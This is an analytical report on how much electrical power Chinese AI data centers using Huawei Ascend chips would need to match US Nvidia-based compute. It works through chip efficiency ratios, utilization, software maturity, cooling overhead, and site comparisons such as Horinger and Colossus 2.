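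Nvidia's efficiency claims are much higher than any of the figures here. It claims a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt for Rubin over Blackwell, and NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* puts the gain over Blackwell Ultra at 30 times for AI agents that write code. Rubin does only 1.6 to 2.3 times as much peak arithmetic per kilowatt as Blackwell Ultra and has about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth per kilowatt (own arithmetic). The rest of the claimed gains must come from how well the whole system handles particular tasks. Nvidia measured the 30-fold gain itself. SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 inference*, an outside check, found that Rubin leads clearly in some comparisons and by less in others.

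### Whether the gap is closing

The efficiency gap between individual Huawei and Nvidia chips has widened since 2020. According to specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected, Huawei's first Ascend 910, which TSMC made, delivered 0.83 teraFLOP/s of 16-bit compute per watt, slightly more than the 0.78 of Nvidia's 2020 A100. In 2022, the Ascend 910B reached 0.94 and Nvidia's H100 reached 1.41, about 1.5 times as much. In 2024, the 910C reached about 1.1 and the B200 reached 2.25, about twice as much. Nvidia's efficiency grew by about 30% a year and Huawei's by 5–6% (own arithmetic).

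The FP16 efficiency of Huawei's complete systems has improved little. The Atlas 900 PoD, a cabinet with 64 first-generation Ascends, delivers about 0.38 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt at its maximum draw of 43 kW. The CloudMatrix reached 0.54, but the Atlas 950 falls back to about 0.35 if its cabinets draw their full 100 kW. Most of the efficiency gain since the CloudMatrix has come from supporting shorter number formats. Huawei can't easily repeat that gain, because the Ascend 950 already supports FP4, as do Nvidia's chips.

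In FP8 and FP4, the ratio has shown no clear trend over the past two years. It was 4.6 for the CloudMatrix against the GB200, 3.3 to 4.5 for the Atlas 950 against Blackwell Ultra, and about 7 for the Atlas 950 against Rubin. It would fall to about 5 with the Atlas 960E. The ratio rises when Nvidia releases a new generation and falls when Huawei does, so its value at any one time can be misleading.

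Huawei plans to increase compute per chip every year, but that doesn't necessarily mean more compute per watt. Xu said the Ascend 950 would deliver 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8, the 960 2, and the 970, due in 2028, 4. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's process can't provide most of that increase. The 970 will probably use a slightly newer process that fits about 20% more transistors into the same area, so Huawei will have to get nearly all of the fourfold gain from larger dies or more dies in each package. Each extra die adds arithmetic units, which need more power to run.

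Bigger chips can still save some power. If each chip does more, Huawei needs fewer host processors, switches and transceivers for the same compute, and in the CloudMatrix those accounted for more than half of the power gap with Nvidia. Engineers can also use extra silicon to run more arithmetic units at a lower voltage, which takes less energy per operation. But Huawei has little reason to do this while good dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are scarce and electricity is not, because it gets more total compute by running every chip at a higher voltage.

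Nvidia's chips are also getting bigger, and TSMC is moving to better processes faster than SMIC. Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold lead in transistor density to last through 2030. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made ones before 2030. Nvidia also plans to start stacking layers of transistors in its Feynman generation in 2028, which would raise its density lead to nearly fourfold. Stacking doesn't make each transistor more efficient, though, so the power ratio would probably not grow as much.

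Huawei is responding with its own stacking technique, called LogicFolding. The company plans to use it first in its Kirin smartphone chips, and reports that the folded 2026 version uses 41% less power, partly because signals travel shorter distances. If an Ascend chip saved as much, it would do about 1.7 times as much work per watt, and a power ratio of 4 would drop to about 2.4 (own arithmetic).

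But the first Ascend with LogicFolding is due only in 2030, and heat makes the technique much harder to use in AI chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, according to Epoch AI, and an Ascend draws hundreds. Huawei's target for 2031 is a density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometer process. Even if Huawei reached it, Epoch AI expects the chip to use more power than one made on a real 1.4-nanometer process.

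### Bernstein's 25% and 50%

Bernstein assumes that Chinese AI chips are about 25% as power-efficient as American ones today and will be more than 50% as efficient by 2035. These figures correspond to a power ratio of about 4 now and a little under 2 by 2035.

The figure for today lies within the range of 3.3 to 4.5 for the Atlas 950 against Blackwell Ultra in FP8 and FP4. It is too pessimistic for 16-bit work on the 910C, which reaches about 40% of US efficiency, and too optimistic against Rubin, where the Atlas 950 reaches about 14%. Since Rubin is only beginning to reach customers, a ratio of about 4 is a fair average for equipment companies bought in 2025 and 2026.

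The figure for 2035 is harder to defend. The efficiency of Chinese chips would have to grow about 8% a year faster than that of American chips for nine years. If Nvidia kept improving efficiency by 30% a year, Chinese chips would have to become about 21 times as efficient as they are now. At the 5–6% a year that Huawei managed from 2019 to 2024, they would be less than twice as efficient (own arithmetic). Even if Nvidia slowed to 15% a year, Chinese chips would need to become about seven times as efficient.

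Bernstein's forecast could come true if US progress slows sharply in the 2030s, or if China builds its own advanced lithography machines and LogicFolding works on large chips. Huawei's published schedule for Ascend chips includes none of this before 2030, so any narrowing would have to happen mostly in the five years after that. If the ratio instead stays near 4, a 2035 estimate based on Bernstein's 50% will understate the power China needs by half.

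## How do idle chips, software and cooling change the estimate?

The power ratios so far compare machines at their peak arithmetic rate. Real machines run well below that rate, some stand idle, and the buildings that house them also use electricity. Based on the published evidence, at a power ratio of 3 China would need about 2 to 8 GW to match 1 GW of US compute. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how close Chinese systems get to their peak speed on real work.

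### Three meanings of "utilization"

Analysts use the word "utilization" for three different quantities, and each affects the estimate in its own way.

The formula has no term for the busy share, which is the proportion of installed chips working on a job at a given moment. If China wants to match the compute that the United States has installed, idle chips don't matter, because they count on both sides. If it wants to match the work that US chips do, it has to install extra chips to cover for the idle ones, and an analyst has to multiply the formula's result by the US busy share divided by the Chinese one.

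The formula's performance term is realized performance, the share of peak speed that a chip reaches while it works. For training, engineers usually report it as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the amount of arithmetic the model strictly requires divided by the amount the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time.

Average power draw as a share of rated draw is used to convert gigawatts of capacity into terawatt-hours of energy, and it doesn't change the formula. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that chips are in use 80% of the time for training and 40% for inference (running a trained model for users). It uses the average, 60%, so a 400 MW site draws about 240 MW on average over the year.

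The three measures can differ widely for the same chip. During a training run, a chip is busy all day, but it may reach only 30% of its peak speed while drawing much of its rated power.

Idle chips increase the grid capacity China needs much more than the energy it uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that US chips are busy 80% of the time and Chinese chips 40%, and that an idle chip draws a fifth of its rated power. China then needs twice as many chips, and twice the grid capacity, to do the same work. But the US chips draw 84% of their rated power on average and the Chinese chips 52%, so China uses only about 24% more energy.

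### How much capacity stands idle

Mint reports that some Chinese data centers have utilization rates as low as 20%, but doesn't name a source or say which kind of utilization it means. It blames local governments for mismanaging their investments and building many centers to low standards. In Yanggao, a county in Shanxi province that officials promote as a computing hub, a manager said that less than 0.1% of the chips in a giant data center could do the calculations needed to train AI models. ChinaTalk also describes many Chinese data centers as idle, and blames a shortage of advanced chips and demand that hasn't arrived yet.

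For most purposes, it would be a mistake to assume busy shares of 20% in China and 60% in the US, which would triple the power China needs to match US work. The idle sites seem to be largely those that lack good AI chips, so they are a poor guide to how busy a new cluster of Ascends would be. Huawei's chips are scarce, so they are more likely to have a queue of users. For a single large site, it is reasonable to assume the same busy share in both countries. That assumption is much weaker for a national total that includes the local-government sites.

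### How much of their peak speed chips reach in training

Huawei's engineers have published several MFU figures for training on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from Huawei's Pangu team, covers a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 Ascends. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei and Zhejiang University, covers a 505-billion-parameter model trained on 384 Ascend 910Cs and a much smaller one trained on 64. Both large models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves arithmetic but makes the chips exchange data constantly.

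*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for training on Nvidia's B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip. *Mecellem Models* (2026) gives figures for further training of two small models on Turkish text, using Nvidia H100s.

| Training run | Chips | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE*, 718 billion parameters | about 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, 505 billion parameters, MoE | 384 Ascend 910C | 19.1% |
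| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, not MoE | 64 Ascend 910C | 48.0% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Nvidia B300 | 21% |
| *Mecellem Models*, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | Nvidia H100 | about 19–21% |

The runs differ too much to show that Ascends are more efficient than Nvidia chips, even though the Ascend figures look as good or better. A model that isn't MoE needs less communication, which makes 48% easier to reach. The most comparable figures are probably Sun and colleagues' 19.1% and the 21% on the B300, since the Beam team also counts only the parameters active for each token. By those two figures, the Chinese system reaches about 90% of the US level.

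Even that comparison depends on the peak speed assumed for the 910C. Sun and colleagues use about 353 teraFLOP/s for each of its two dies, while *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 378.9. With the higher figure, the Chinese system's utilization falls from 19.1% to 17.8%, or about 85% of the US level (own arithmetic).

The Ascend results also come from developers tuning their own systems. The 19.1% is an average over 21 training steps of about 7.5 seconds each, less than three minutes in total. The chips spent 65% of each step computing, 31% waiting for communication and the rest idle.

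Runs that last for weeks lose more time to failures. On the B300, restarts alone lowered the average from 21% to 18%. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes that a large cluster of Chinese chips makes progress only 40–75% of the time. If the chips reach 30% of their peak while they run, they would average 12–22% of peak overall (own arithmetic).

Cunningham's model gives a much larger gap in training than the MFU figures do. He estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra, has about five times the raw compute of an Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much training work. Per unit of raw compute, the Ascend would then do only 50–63% as much training work as the GB300 (own arithmetic). The low end may be too pessimistic, but the model allows for downtime that the short tests leave out. A range of 50–90% for training seems fair, with the upper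 end based on measurements and the lower end on modeling.

### Why inference narrows the gap

Slow memory holds a chip back more when a job has low arithmetic intensity, meaning it does few operations for each byte it reads from memory. A chip's top speed on a job is either its peak rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the job's arithmetic intensity, whichever is lower.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 can reach its peak of 300 petaFLOP/s only on jobs that do at least 244 operations per byte moved to or from memory, while Nvidia's GB200 rack needs about 312 to reach its peak (own arithmetic from the memory bandwidths ChinaTalk gives). Huawei's machine has more memory bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic, so it loses a smaller share of its peak speed on jobs that do fewer operations per byte.

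At 200 operations per byte, the CloudMatrix could reach 82% of its peak and the GB200 rack 64%. The Chinese system would then reach a share of its peak 1.28 times as large, which would lower the 16-bit power ratio from 2.3 to about 1.8. Above 312 operations per byte, memory no longer limits either system and the ratio returns to 2.3.

ChinaTalk uses 200 as an average for large training jobs, which would mean memory access limits even training. The Pangu team simulated about 10,000 model designs on Ascend chips, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* concludes instead that arithmetic usually limits training, while memory access limits inference. If that is right, Huawei's advantage in memory bandwidth helps mostly when its chips answer users' requests.

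*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow, reports tests using the DeepSeek-R1 model. Each Huawei 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second, compared with 2,172 for an H100 in tests by others. Because the 910C has a lower peak rate, it did about 17% more work per unit of peak compute. When reading prompts, it did 18% more by the same measure than the H100 in the standard configuration, but 5% less than DeepSeek's best result on the H800.

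These results came from converting the model to 8-bit integers (INT8), which the 910C handles at twice its 16-bit speed. In 16 benchmarks, the converted model was about as accurate as the original. The CloudMatrix needs 4.6 times the power of a GB200 for calculations in FP8, but about 2.4 times if the work can use INT8 instead (own arithmetic). The lower ratio helps with running models, but the higher one still applies to training like DeepSeek's, which uses FP8, according to Cunningham.

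The comparison has weaknesses besides being run by Huawei. The H100 processed larger batches of requests and responded slightly more slowly, and its result includes a simulated speed-up from predicting more than one token at a time. Output also depends heavily on how quickly users want answers. When Zuo and colleagues required a new token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, the 910C's output fell to 538 tokens a second.

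Live services run slower than tests on any hardware. DeepSeek's production service on H800s processed prompts at about half the speed of its best test on the same type of chip. Two months after the first paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported 2,400 generated tokens a second per 910C, 24% more than the first paper did. The two setups differ, so better software may explain only part of the gain.

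An older figure is less favorable to Huawei. Press reports in early 2025 said DeepSeek's researchers had found that a 910C gives about 60% of an H100's inference performance. Because the 910C has about 77% of the H100's 16-bit peak, this means the share of its peak that it achieves is nearly 80% of the share the H100 achieves (own arithmetic). Using 60% in the formula would count the 910C's lower peak twice, since the power ratio already accounts for it.

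Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does only 2.9 to 3.3 times as much inference work as the newer 950DT, despite having about five times the raw compute. The 950DT would therefore use a share of its peak compute 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the GB300's. He also estimates that the two chips use about the same energy per generated token.

That last claim looks optimistic. For it to hold, three Huawei chips would have to draw no more power than one GB300, which is rated at about 1,400 watts. Each could then use only about 450 watts, but the related Ascend 950PR card draws nearly 600. Based on the power ratings of whole cabinets, the Chinese system would need about twice as much power per token (own arithmetic), although cabinets normally draw less than their rating.

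Estimating inference power from the memory-bandwidth ratio of 1.3 to 2.2 and also assuming higher realized performance for Huawei's chips would count the same advantage twice.

### What immature software costs

CANN, Huawei's less mature counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, dates from 2018. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

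A failure like that can't be expressed as a percentage in the formula, and there is now other evidence. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without ever returning to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible. But Meituan didn't disclose how long the run took or how much of the chips' peak speed it used, and the chips were probably older than the 910C. He also notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, still seem to keep Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

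*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) is an independent user's account of running two DeepSeek-based models on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to patch Huawei's version of the serving software in twelve places. Under sustained load, faults inside the chips crashed the service often enough that Yu set up a program to check it every 30 seconds and restart it when it was down.

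Yu also turned off features that Huawei's own tests relied on. In those tests, Zuo and colleagues had the chips guess one token ahead and assumed that 70% of the guesses were right, which yields up to 1.7 tokens per step instead of one. Yu thought it safest to disable this feature because it was unstable. For a model that also handled images, Yu disabled a fast method of passing data between chips. One service's total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell at six or more.

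Yu chose unusually demanding models, took only rough measurements and had no Nvidia machine for comparison, so the study can't supply a number for the formula. It does suggest that Huawei's published inference results are closer to an upper limit than to what most Chinese companies get.

Software can also improve quickly, because a company can update it on chips it already has. Sun and colleagues' training program reached 48.0% MFU on 64 Ascends, compared with 35.7% for a widely used program on the same chips, so it did 34% more training per second. Gains like this reduce the number of chips and gigawatts China needs. Nvidia users will get some of these gains too, but Ascend's less mature software probably has more room to improve.

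### Cooling and other overhead

The largest US data-center operators report annual average PUEs of 1.08 (Meta), 1.1 (Google), 1.15 (Amazon's AWS) and 1.18 (Microsoft), according to ChinaTalk. Each figure is an average across all of a company's data centers, so a new AI site could have a lower PUE. Peak values are higher, about 1.3 for the AI data centers in Epoch AI's database.

The Chinese government's targets give a rough guide to power usage effectiveness in China. In 2024 the government set a goal of bringing the national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025, with a limit of 1.25 for large new data centers. Operators' actual results can differ from these targets, and the national average includes many old and small sites that would never house a frontier AI cluster.

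The best Chinese sites may already match American ones in cooling efficiency. The Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in Zhengzhou, immerses its equipment in a liquid that absorbs heat as it evaporates. After a visit, Li (2026) reported in *GT Economic Investigates*, published in the state-run Global Times, that almost all of the site's electricity goes into computing. That would mean a PUE not far above 1.0, though this rests on a journalist's description, not a measurement. Li contrasts the site with American campuses that use a lot of power for air cooling, but US averages are around 1.1, so Sugon's cooling could save at most about a tenth of the electricity.

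Chinese and US figures must both be averages or both be peaks. Dividing a Chinese peak of 1.3 by a US average of 1.1 would add 18% to the estimate even if the two sites were identical.

### How much each assumption matters

The table shows the facility power China would need to match the compute from 1 GW of US facility power. It assumes a power ratio of 3, a US PUE of 1.1 and chips that are equally busy in both countries. The percentages are China's realized performance relative to the US level. All results are this report's own calculations.

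| Chinese realized performance | Where the figure comes from | PUE 1.1 | PUE 1.25 | PUE 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cunningham's model of training, low end | 6.0 GW | 6.8 GW | 8.2 GW |
| 80% | DeepSeek's reported inference result for the 910C | 3.8 GW | 4.3 GW | 5.1 GW |
| 90% | Closest pair of measured training runs | 3.3 GW | 3.8 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 100% | Same as the US | 3.0 GW | 3.4 GW | 4.1 GW |
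| 120% | Huawei's inference tests against the H100 | 2.5 GW | 2.8 GW | 3.4 GW |
| 150% | Cunningham's model of inference, low end | 2.0 GW | 2.3 GW | 2.7 GW |

Realized performance affects the estimate most. The power requirement in the bottom row is a third of that in the top row, while raising PUE from 1.1 to 1.5 adds only 36%. A new site that meets the 1.25 PUE limit needs at most 14% more power than one with a PUE of 1.1.

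Much of the range in realized performance comes from differences between kinds of work, so the range narrows once we know what the chips are used for. At a PUE of 1.25, training would need roughly 3.8 to 6.8 GW and inference 2.3 to 4.3 GW. The share of chips that are busy could matter as much, but only if the goal is to match the work done across both countries. If 40% of Chinese chips were busy, compared with 60% of US chips, every figure in the table would rise by half.

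## How much power would match one large US data center?

In August 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 0.95 GW of IT power. Matching its peak compute with the Huawei equipment now running at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, would take about 2.3 GW. Other published claims imply 2 to 9 GW for each gigawatt of American equipment. Figures in this section are IT power unless otherwise noted.

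### Scaling Horinger up to Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the power of Huawei's campus from satellite images. They assumed that the computers inside could draw no more power than the visible cooling units could remove as heat. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because its roofs have too few cooling towers for AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four buildings with dense cooling and a combined capacity of 286 MW.

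Three of the four buildings appear to be running. One image shows water vapor over a cooling tower, and another shows colored smears on the cooling fans that indicate moving blades. The fourth building was complete by September, and Cottier and Bye expect it to start operating by December.

The 286 MW figure is what the cooling could support, so it is not the number to scale up. On its page for the site, Epoch AI puts the three running buildings at 170 MW and expects 216 MW once the fourth opens. The 216 MW is lower than 286 MW because Epoch AI accounts for empty racks, multiplying each building's capacity by the reported rack occupancy of the surrounding district, about 76%. Applying 76% to 286 MW gives 217 MW (own arithmetic).

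The three buildings hold an estimated 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, its page on the Memphis site, gives 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW for August, which is 14 times as much compute. The rest is own arithmetic:

- Horinger: 170 MW ÷ 81,000 H100e = 2.10 kW per H100e
- Colossus 2: 946 MW ÷ 1,112,000 H100e = 0.85 kW per H100e
- Power ratio: 2.10 ÷ 0.85 = 2.5
- Colossus 2's compute on Horinger's equipment: 1,112,000 × 2.10 kW = 2.3 GW

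Dividing the study's full 286 MW by the 81,000 H100e would give a higher estimate, 3.9 GW, but that counts the power for four full buildings and the chips in only three partly filled ones. Using the cooling capacity of just the three running buildings, about 224 MW, would still give 3.1 GW.

Cooling and electrical losses add to the power needed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a default peak PUE of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. With a PUE of 1.4 for both, Colossus 2 would need 1.3 GW from the grid or its own turbines, and the Chinese equivalent would need 3.3 GW.

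### Why the Horinger ratio is partly an assumption

Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye inferred the number from the site's power. They estimated when each building opened and assumed it held the chips Huawei was selling four months earlier. That gave a mix of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in the first building and only 910Cs in the others, for a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

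These totals come to 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, which is close to the 1.46 kW per chip that a CloudMatrix 384 draws. Dividing Horinger's power by its compute therefore roughly reproduces the efficiency used in the estimate.

The available cross-checks don't establish how many chips each megawatt feeds. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that Epoch AI compared its 286 MW estimate with Horinger's 304 MW electrical substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both are near the estimate, but they support only the power figure. Cottier and Bye also note that Horinger's 910Cs would be about 11% of all those sold by the end of March 2026. That share is plausible, but 6% or 20% would be too.

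Their 90% interval for Horinger's compute runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If Horinger's power were exactly 170 MW, matching Colossus 2 would take between 1.3 and 5.3 GW. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because part of the interval reflects uncertainty about Horinger's power. If Horinger had 20% more power, it would also have about 20% more chips, so its compute per megawatt would stay about the same.

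Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* implies a somewhat lower power requirement. It covers another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and estimates 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, all from Ascend 910Cs. At that rate of 1.8 kW per H100e, Colossus 2's compute would take 2.0 GW. The few 910Bs at Horinger explain only a small part of the difference, since the buildings there that hold only 910Cs still come to nearly 2.1 kW. Epoch AI's two estimates for the same chip therefore differ by about a sixth.

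The American side is better documented. SpaceX's IPO filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s with over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes these figures to cover only the servers. Its own figure of 946 MW is about 14% higher than their sum, which matches the margin it allows elsewhere for switches and management computers. So Colossus 2 had about 440,000 Blackwell chips in August and used a little over 2 kW per chip, including that other equipment.

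### A target that keeps moving

By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e. Matching that compute with Horinger's equipment would take 3.1 GW (own arithmetic), about 0.8 GW more than a few months earlier, though neither side's chips had changed.

SemiAnalysis expects faster growth. *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports its estimate that the site's power has risen from 0.4 GW in January and could reach 2.4 GW by the end of the year, based on how fast SpaceX is installing power equipment. If the 2.4 GW includes cooling and losses, the IT power would be about 1.7 GW at a PUE of 1.4, and China would need about 4.2 GW to match it. If the 2.4 GW is all IT power, China would need about 5.9 GW.

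Horinger is growing much more slowly. Epoch AI expects one more building by early 2028, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950 chips. At 76% occupancy, the building would hold 76,000 chips, draw 135 MW and add 37,000 H100e. It would use about 1.8 kW per chip, somewhat more than the 1.56 kW implied by the 100 kW supply of an Atlas 950 cabinet.

The new building will need 3.6 kW per H100e, compared with 2.1 kW in the existing ones, and matching Colossus 2's August compute with similar equipment would take 4.1 GW. Most of the apparent drop in efficiency comes from the H100e conversion, which counts the 910C at its 16-bit rate and the 950 at its FP8 rate. In FP8, each 910C would deliver only about half as many H100e, and the existing buildings would need 4.2 kW per H100e. Matching Colossus 2 in FP8 would then take 4.7 GW of 910Cs or 4.1 GW of 950s, so the 950 is slightly more efficient.

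### The claim that 1 GW of Vera Rubin equals 9 GW of Huawei systems

In 2026 the investment analyst behind Radio Free Mobile claimed that matching 1 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would take about 9 GW of Huawei systems. But the rack figures published with the claim imply about 29 GW with the Ascend 950 or about 13 GW with the Ascend 960.

The 9 GW is still close to what the two machines' specifications suggest. At the FP4 power ratios of 7 to 10 calculated earlier, matching 1 GW of Rubin racks would take 7 to 10 GW of Atlas 950s, depending on which of Rubin's two FP4 ratings applies. If each Rubin rack draws only 224 kW, the low estimate, the range rises to 8.8 to 12.5 GW (own arithmetic).

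The 29 is much harder to explain. The closest match is a ratio of about 25, which requires using the lower rack power and wrongly comparing Rubin's higher FP4 rating with the Ascend 950's FP8 rating, even though the Ascend 950 also does FP4 arithmetic, twice as fast as FP8. The drop from 29 to 13 also looks too large. It would require the Ascend 960 to do more than twice as much work as the 950 on the same power, but the launch figures for the Atlas 960E suggest a ratio of about 5 against Rubin, down from about 7 for the Atlas 950.

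So 9 GW is a reasonable figure for peak FP4 arithmetic on the Ascend 950, even though the published basis for that figure doesn't support it. It is a poor figure for text generation, which memory speed often limits. Matching only the memory bandwidth of 1 GW of Rubin would take about 2.2 GW of Atlas 950s.

### Four Huawei chips for one Nvidia chip

The third estimate comes from a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supposedly said that four Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. OKDIARIO, a Spanish news site, attributes a more specific version to Liang, in which a model with 800 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) could require either 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s.

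OKDIARIO converts the Nvidia half into power. A rack of 72 GB300s can draw up to 142 kW, so 50,000 chips would fill about 695 racks and draw 99 MW. SpaceX's filing gives almost the same result, at 2 kW per GB300. (It also makes the 169 kW estimated earlier for a Blackwell Ultra rack look too high. At 142 kW, the Atlas 950's power ratio against it would be about 4 in FP8. In FP4, where Nvidia rates the rack at about 1,080 petaFLOP/s, it would be nearly 6.)

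Huawei has published no total power for the Atlas 950, so this estimate uses the cabinet rating of 100 kW. At 64 chips per cabinet, 200,000 chips would fill 3,125 cabinets and draw about 313 MW. With the 1.8 kW per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's next building, the total would be 355 MW. Four times as many chips would therefore draw roughly 3.2 to 3.6 times as much power (own arithmetic).

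OKDIARIO cautions that four Huawei chips could use less, similar or more electricity than one GB300. They are very unlikely to use less, because each chip would have to run on under 500 watts, including its share of the switches and host processors, and the Ascend 950PR card alone needs nearly 600 watts.

Whether four is right depends on the job, which the transcript doesn't specify. Cunningham concludes that four is reasonable for running models and much too low for training them. We applied his ratios to the same 50,000 GB300s, which draw 99 MW. The power figures are our own calculations and assume 1.56 kW per Ascend.

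| What has to match | Ascend 950s per GB300 | Ascend 950s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Cunningham's model | 2.9 to 3.3 | 145,000 to 165,000 | 230 to 260 MW |
| Liang's reported remark | 4 | 200,000 | 313 MW |
| Peak arithmetic | about 5 | 250,000 | 390 MW |
| Training, Cunningham's model | 8 to 10 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 625 to 780 MW |

Liang reportedly also said that DeepSeek had access to about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated with 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends in CloudMatrix machines would draw about 23 MW. Four thousand Blackwells would need about 8 MW, so the Huawei chips would draw 2.9 times as much power. DeepSeek's chips may be the newer 950s, in which case they would draw about 25 MW.

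The remark about the 800-billion-parameter model may not account for training time. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, and that 50,000 GB300s could in theory do so in about five. A model with 800 billion active parameters needs 7.7 times as much computation if it trains on the same amount of text. The 50,000 GB300s would then take about 38 days and the 200,000 Ascends about 94 (own arithmetic).

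If Liang meant that 200,000 Huawei chips could train the model at all, the claim holds up, and a Chinese lab would need 313 MW. If he meant they would finish as quickly as the Nvidia chips, the lab would need nearly 500,000 chips and more than 750 MW. Training for longer reduces the grid capacity needed but saves little energy. At full rated power, the 94-day run would use about 700 GWh, almost eight times as much as the 38-day run on Nvidia chips.

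### What drives the spread

The table applies all of these estimates to Colossus 2 as it stood in August, with 946 MW and 440,000 Blackwell chips. The last row assumes a US company filled the same 946 MW with Rubin racks instead. Every result is this report's own calculation.

| Huawei equipment and basis of comparison | IT power needed |
|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, as at VNET Bayin Ulanqab, 16-bit rate | 2.0 GW |
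| Ascend 910C, as at Horinger, 16-bit rate | 2.3 GW |
| Ascend 910C, as at Horinger, FP8 | 4.7 GW |
| Ascend 950, as in Horinger's next building, FP8 | 4.1 GW |
| Ascend 950, Cunningham's inference ratio | 2.0 to 2.3 GW |
| Ascend 950, four chips for one | 2.8 GW |
| Ascend 950, Cunningham's training ratio | 5.5 to 6.9 GW |
| Ascend 950, against Rubin in FP4 | 6.7 to 9.6 GW |

The answer depends most on which generation of chips the US data center uses. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned data center that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. If it ran on Blackwells, matching it with Horinger's current equipment would take about 5.6 GW. If it ran on Rubins, matching it would take about 16 GW of Atlas 950s or about 11 GW of Atlas 960Es.

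The maker of the US chip matters too, so a site's power draw can be a misleading guide to its compute. The New Carlisle data center that Amazon built for Anthropic draws 1,037 MW, more than Colossus 2 did in August, but Epoch AI puts its compute at only 818,000 H100e because it uses Amazon's own Trainium chips. Matching it with Horinger's equipment would take about 1.7 GW, or 1.7 times as much power.

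The choice of number format can change an estimate by a factor of two for the same hardware. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster would join 524,288 Ascend 950DTs. It would reach 1 zettaFLOP/s in FP4 but only 524 exaFLOP/s in FP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). Colossus 2 had about 2.2 zettaFLOP/s of 8-bit compute in August. The SuperCluster would have less than a quarter of that in FP8, but using its FP4 figure would make it look nearly half as large as Colossus 2. Matching Colossus 2 in FP8 would take just over four SuperClusters, whose compute cabinets could together draw about 3.4 GW.

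The two Cunningham rows differ because the same chips' realized performance is different in training and inference. Matching a US data center's training takes about three times as much power as matching its inference. If Colossus 2 split its capacity evenly between the two, a Chinese equivalent would need roughly 3.7 to 4.6 GW by Cunningham's ratios.

Some of these adjustments overlap, so they can't all be multiplied together. Cunningham's training ratio of eight to ten already includes the fivefold gap in raw arithmetic, so applying it on top of an FP8 power ratio would count that gap twice. The H100e figures for the 910C carry the same risk of double counting because they already assume 16-bit work. Doubling Horinger's 2.3 GW to adjust for FP8 training, then dividing by realized performance, gives about 5.2 GW if Chinese systems achieve 90% of the US level and 9.3 GW if they achieve 50%.

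## How much power would match the United States as a whole?

China would need roughly 36 to 45 GW to match every AI chip in the United States at the end of 2025 with Huawei equipment. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output alone would take about 60 to 71 GW, and matching the US total could take 220 to 520 GW by 2030. All figures in this section are IT power unless otherwise noted. Facility power is a quarter higher at a PUE of 1.25, China's limit for large new data centers.

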